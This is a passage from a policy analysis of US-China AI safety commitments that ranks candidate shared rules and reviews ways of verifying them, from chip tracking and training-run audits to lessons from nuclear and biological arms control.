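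Anyone can download many Chinese models, so outsiders can test them, and American and British government testers have done so. This testing is valuable, but it depends on the companies' choice to publish their models and requires nothing of the Chinese government. A more telling step would be to let foreign experts examine a model that a company such as Alibaba keeps private, or to publish CAICT's safety results with the developers' names. China also has not joined the network of government AI safety institutes that the United States, Britain and others formed in November 2024.

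In 2018 China told UN talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, that killed indiscriminately and that could learn to exceed what people expected of them. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China was promising to give up very little.

China's interest in AI safety is probably more than a bargaining tactic, because it agreed to the incident channel without getting anything on chips. The party also has selfish reasons to fear an AI system that nobody controls. Its concern about that danger is therefore believable, but that does not mean Beijing would accept a rule that left Chinese developers further behind.

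### The same test for Washington

A Chinese official who judged the United States in this way would find similar gaps. The binding laws in California and New York are the best evidence of American seriousness, but federal testing is voluntary, and the administration has devoted much of its AI policy effort to trying to limit state laws. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it also refused to sign a mild statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China signed.

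Washington bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, one of the world's largest markets, at a large cost to the company. The US government is evidently willing to hurt a leading American company over a danger it takes seriously. Because the danger in this case is Chinese progress, Beijing could fairly see the chip controls as evidence of how much the United States wants to win, and they give no sign that Washington would slow down for safety.

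The United States does better on testing, since OpenAI and Anthropic let CAISI examine their models before release. But Washington reports the results differently for the two countries' companies. CAISI published its unflattering findings about DeepSeek, while Trump's June order provides for classified evaluation of American models. There are good reasons to keep some findings about weapons secret, but the result is that Chinese readers can see where a Chinese model failed and must take the safety of American models largely on trust. OpenAI and Anthropic also block users in China, so Chinese researchers cannot openly test the two companies' best models as Americans can test China's.

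The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in early 2026 after the company insisted on contract terms prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it had no plans for such weapons but would not let a supplier set limits on lawful uses. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not. Nine months later, Bessent presented a promise to keep humans involved as one of the main results of Shenzhen. The promise would be more convincing if either government changed an order, a contract or a weapons programme because of it.

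Neither national government has yet accepted a safety rule that would noticeably slow its own frontier developers. If Americans take the lack of binding Chinese rules as proof of bad faith, Beijing could draw the same conclusion about Washington. It is at least as likely that each government takes some of the dangers seriously but is unwilling to accept limits on its developers for the sake of safety before the other does.

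## Which common rules could be checked and enforced

A government that refuses to limit its developers before its rival does can still accept rules under which it would lose little if the rival cheated. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes an "assurance dilemma," in which two countries may want the same agreement but neither can be sure that the other will keep its word. This dilemma is more serious for some rules than for others. The table ranks seven candidate baseline rules by how much a country would lose if it complied while the other secretly did not, starting with the smallest loss.

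| Rule | What a country gains even if the other cheats | What observers must see to detect a breach | What inspection would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident warnings** | The other side is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | Signs of a serious incident that nobody reported | Software flaws and a company's mistakes |
| **Shared testing methods** | Safer models abroad, and outside criticism of its own tests | Very little, since the recipient can try the method | Almost nothing, if questions about weapons stay secret |
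| **Published safety plans** | Its own public can hold developers to their promises | The plan, and internal records of whether the company follows it | Results of internal tests |
| **Security of model weights** | Protection against thieves, including the other side's spies | The defences around each unreleased model | The defences themselves |
| **Pre-release testing** | Fewer accidents and less misuse at home | Whether the released model is the one that passed the tests | Model weights and test questions |
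| **Limits on dangerous capabilities** | Less risk that its own models help terrorists | What unreleased and military models can do | The most sensitive abilities of those models |
| **Caps on training** | Less risk of losing control of its own systems | Every large computing cluster, and what it is computing | Research methods, chip numbers and military work |

The order is a rough judgement, and a rule's details could move it up or down. In terms of the games described earlier, a country would probably do best to follow the rules at the top whatever its rival did, while a training cap could easily be a prisoner's dilemma.

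### Rules that need little trust

Incident warnings come first because a country that sends one also protects itself. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for the US and China to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four dangers of cooperation: it could speed up AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared protocols than on joint infrastructure and joint evaluations. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already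 know. An evaluation for nuclear or biological weapons can reveal what the testers know about those weapons, and shared computers can also be used to build stronger models.

Testing methods fall on both sides of this division. The United States and China could keep their test questions about weapons private and still agree on how many attempts a test should allow and how to report the results. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a common definition of an AI incident. Their paper compares risks but does not measure benefits, so the safest things to share may not be the most useful.

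Checking a safety plan is harder than publishing one. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes government checks on companies' claims as part of California's approach. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

The United States and China each want to protect their unreleased models whatever the other does, so a rule on the security of model weights needs hardly any trust. Compliance would still be among the hardest to inspect, because a foreign inspector who learned how a laboratory guards its weights would also learn much about how to steal them. The two governments could instead agree on a common standard and each audit its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite cryptography as a precedent, since countries have written security standards together while keeping their own systems secret.

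### Rules that need more checking

A country that tests its models before release is safer from them even if its rival skips the tests, and testing usually causes only a short delay. Moderate checks on compliance may therefore be enough. Observers can test the products that a rival's companies sell. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest developer might recognise the test, and that observers can't learn anything about models used internally by testing public products.

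Both governments would also need a capable testing body. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the agencies in each country that know how to test frontier models are often not the ones with authority. In June 2026 officials reportedly told the US testing centre, CAISI, to pause publishing its evaluation reports.

Limits on dangerous capabilities need more trust, though how much depends on the capability. Both governments gain by keeping help with biological weapons out of commercial products. Finding software flaws is different, because armed forces and intelligence agencies value it. If one country gave up this ability and the other kept it, the first would be exposed to attack. A realistic limit would cover what companies may sell or publish but not classified government models, so it would not reach some of the most dangerous systems.

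A training cap needs the most trust, because cheating could bring a decisive advantage. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody anywhere was training a model above the cap.

### Finding the chips

Frontier training requires thousands of specialised chips, which must be made, shipped, housed and powered. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten verification methods by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. Some need little or none, others need that country's permission, and the rest need rules about the hardware itself.

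Counting chips can start at the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they use, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the processors. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that this concentration makes it feasible to follow each new chip from production to a registered data centre. Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too, since China increasingly makes its own AI chips.

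Finding chips already in use is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could place only 15% of the total in particular buildings. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could locate more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

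Satellites can recognise a large data centre by its cooling equipment, and unusual power consumption is another clue. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that, a site of this size would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in

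10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about nine and a half months. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take about eight years. Satellites are therefore much better at policing a high cap than a low one. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, a safe cap would have to fall, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of the system do.

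Chips can also help to show where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from an AI chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves nothing by itself, but it gives inspectors a reason to look. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive. Export officials do not use it yet, but the paper estimates that they could introduce it in about a year.

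On-site inspection is possible now but labour-intensive, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Inspectors can save time by checking a random sample of serial numbers. If 5% of the chips on a list were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would have to check about 300 for the same chance of detection.

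Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is genuine. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the alleged scheme used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

### Checking what the chips do

A registered data centre could be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues list four things that a government would have to prove:

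- Its declared models and outputs came from the code and data it says they did.
- Those models have the properties that the rules require.
- Its known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- It has no hidden data centres.

A cheater would look for the weakest of the four, so excellent evidence on three of them is not enough.

Records of training runs help with the first two. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe how two countries could check records without reading each other's secrets. Applied to a training run, such a check could work like this:

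1. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data it used in between.
2. It gives the inspectors a "cryptographic commitment" to each record. This short string of characters reveals nothing about the record, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the record later.
3. The inspectors choose some intervals at random and rerun them in a neutral data centre that both countries have inspected and guard together.
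4. If a rerun produces the next saved copy, that part of the record is genuine. The inspectors can also test the finished model there.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The neutral data centre is essential to this scheme, and engineers still have to work out how to build one that both governments would trust with their companies' best models.

To detect unreported work, inspectors can compare the recorded computing with the amount the chips could have done, estimated from their power use. But in a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 3% margin of error could hide the work of 3,000 chips.

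Chips could also report their own use. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which keep data secret during a calculation and can prove which code ran. But the US and China would each have to trust reports from the other's chips, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Any new reporting feature would also take years to spread as companies replaced old hardware.

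Separate monitoring devices can be simpler, so the two countries could build or inspect them together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install some within months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a jointly trusted device that records traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. Amodo is building a pilot that monitors a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns their calculations. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such equipment. These trials are useful, but a rack is much smaller than a frontier data centre.

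Rules that limit research would be harder to check than rules about the size of training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing the algorithms and training data on monitored chips, but acknowledges that this cannot rule out research in secret data centres.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need no new technology. Baker and colleagues include both among six largely independent sources of evidence. The others are national intelligence and three kinds of technical monitoring. Imperfect sources can be strong in combination. If three independent methods each caught half of all breaches, together they would catch 87.5%. Whistleblowing might work less well in China, where an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors could go to prison, than in California, which protects AI employees who report serious dangers.

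Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not reliably verify rules about data-centre computing in 2025, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, so the promise Bessent described about human involvement in military decisions would be very hard to check. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed the July 2026 petition on pacing (Nolan, 2026). They also said that the tools for slowing research were not yet available (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

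Work on these tools does not have to wait for a treaty. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Chinese and Western researchers have already begun working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific claims that each could check.

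### Nuclear missiles and biological weapons

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but that inspectors might also spy. The two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which required intrusive inspection.

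Later nuclear agreements also relied at first on what each side could see for itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which they could count by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. Such access still depended on political relations. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

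The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

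Missiles were also easier to inspect than biological weapons. Daley, drawing on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, notes that a missile silo is large and fixed in place, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors looking for biological weapons would have to enter ordinary companies. When governments later tried to add checks to the convention, they also disagreed about commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

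AI resembles both nuclear and biological weapons in how it could be verified. A large data centre is about as conspicuous as a missile silo, but like a fermenter it has many legitimate uses. Counting chips is therefore closer to nuclear arms control, and checking what a model can do is closer to verifying a ban on biological weapons. If governments agreed to limit dangerous capabilities without any means of checking compliance, their agreement would have the same main weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention.

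Better monitoring instruments can also make agreement harder. Daley notes that even a narrow record of chip use may reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected country then restricts access, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and domestic opponents use the remaining doubt to attack the deal. He recommends monitors that let the inspected country see what information they collect and pass on, and wants the two countries to test them together before negotiating. Scientists did similar joint testing for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

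### Responding to a breach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, can report breaches but relies on governments to punish them, mainly through the Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so the Council could not penalise either country, and each would have to respond on its own if the other cheated.

The simplest response to a violation is to stop complying. If China exceeded a training cap, for example, American developers could resume training. This threat deters cheating only if detection comes early enough. Daley cautions that a system provides information but no warning if it discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. If a run took four months, annual inspections would often come too late, while monthly checks with a two-week limit on disputes would usually leave time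 to act.

A treaty violation can take years to remedy, even after satellites detect it. In 1983 the United States spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union admitted the violation only in 1989, when it agreed to dismantle the radar. Six years would be far too long for a dispute about AI. Even if its rival agreed to delete a banned model, a government could not be sure that every copy was gone.

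Penalties should match the breach. A late incident report might justify a formal complaint, while a hidden data centre might justify suspending the agreement. Daley suggests extra inspections or the loss of market access as intermediate penalties, and wants the parties to agree on the penalties in advance. The parties could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach, as nuclear inspectors often do.

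Cutting off chip supplies would be a stronger penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt the production of advanced chips as a last resort, because so few companies are involved. But most of those companies are in the United States or in places that depend on it for security, so Beijing would see this as a punishment that only China could suffer. The threat will also weaken as China builds its own chip industry. Another option is to design chips to stop working unless they are regularly authorised. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement of this kind, because a party that could disable the chips alone would have enormous power.

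Companies would probably commit most breaches of the milder rules, so the agreement could require each government to penalise its own developers for them and publish what it did.

### Published weights

Most of these methods help little once a developer publishes a model, because a small group can run a copy on far fewer chips than training it required. Baker and colleagues largely leave such small-scale use out of their analysis.

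Each country can test the other's published models without permission, but a dangerous model can't be withdrawn once it is published. A common rule would therefore have to apply before publication. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if necessary. Testers should also try versions with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

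Other countries could easily see whether a developer had observed the waiting period. Chinese companies publish more of their best models than American companies do, so the rule would burden them more, and Beijing might ask for something in return.

### Other countries and the United Nations

RAND estimates that the United States and China together have 89% of the world's AI computing capacity. They could therefore begin with incident warnings, safety plans and pre-release testing without other countries. A training cap would need more participants, because developers could otherwise move their work to countries without one. Countries that host large data centres would have to enforce the cap, and those that make chips or chipmaking equipment would have to help count the chips.

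Other countries could also supply inspectors or host the neutral data centre. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026), a study of scientific papers, found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had built closer research ties with both the US and China. But research ties are a weak guide to neutrality. Japan and the Netherlands have both restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so Beijing might not accept either as a host.

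The IAEA is the usual model for an international inspectorate, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of its tools would suit AI. Its accounting for nuclear material resembles a register of chips. But nuclear inspectors can also swab a site for traces of past enrichment, and a finished training run leaves no such residue in a building. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA already inspects sites in China alongside Chinese agencies. This shows that Beijing can accept foreign inspectors, although as a recognised nuclear power China chooses which civilian sites to offer.

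The UN's AI bodies have no comparable powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can inspect a laboratory. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, has proposed a more ambitious system centred on the UN. According to AI Safety in China, it would include shared testing tools, early warnings across borders, and emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. Such a system is unlikely soon because Washington opposes global governance. But the two countries could adopt the testing tools and warnings between themselves and let others join later.

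The United States and China might find it easier to work together on the Biological Weapons Convention, which both have joined. AI Safety in China reports that Xiao Xi, a Chinese scholar of international relations, has criticised the convention's lack of binding verification. It also reports that Trump and a senior State Department official expressed support in 2025 for using AI to verify the convention. A joint project on this kind of verification would give experts from both countries practice in designing checks that both sides trust, without sending inspectors into either country's frontier laboratories.
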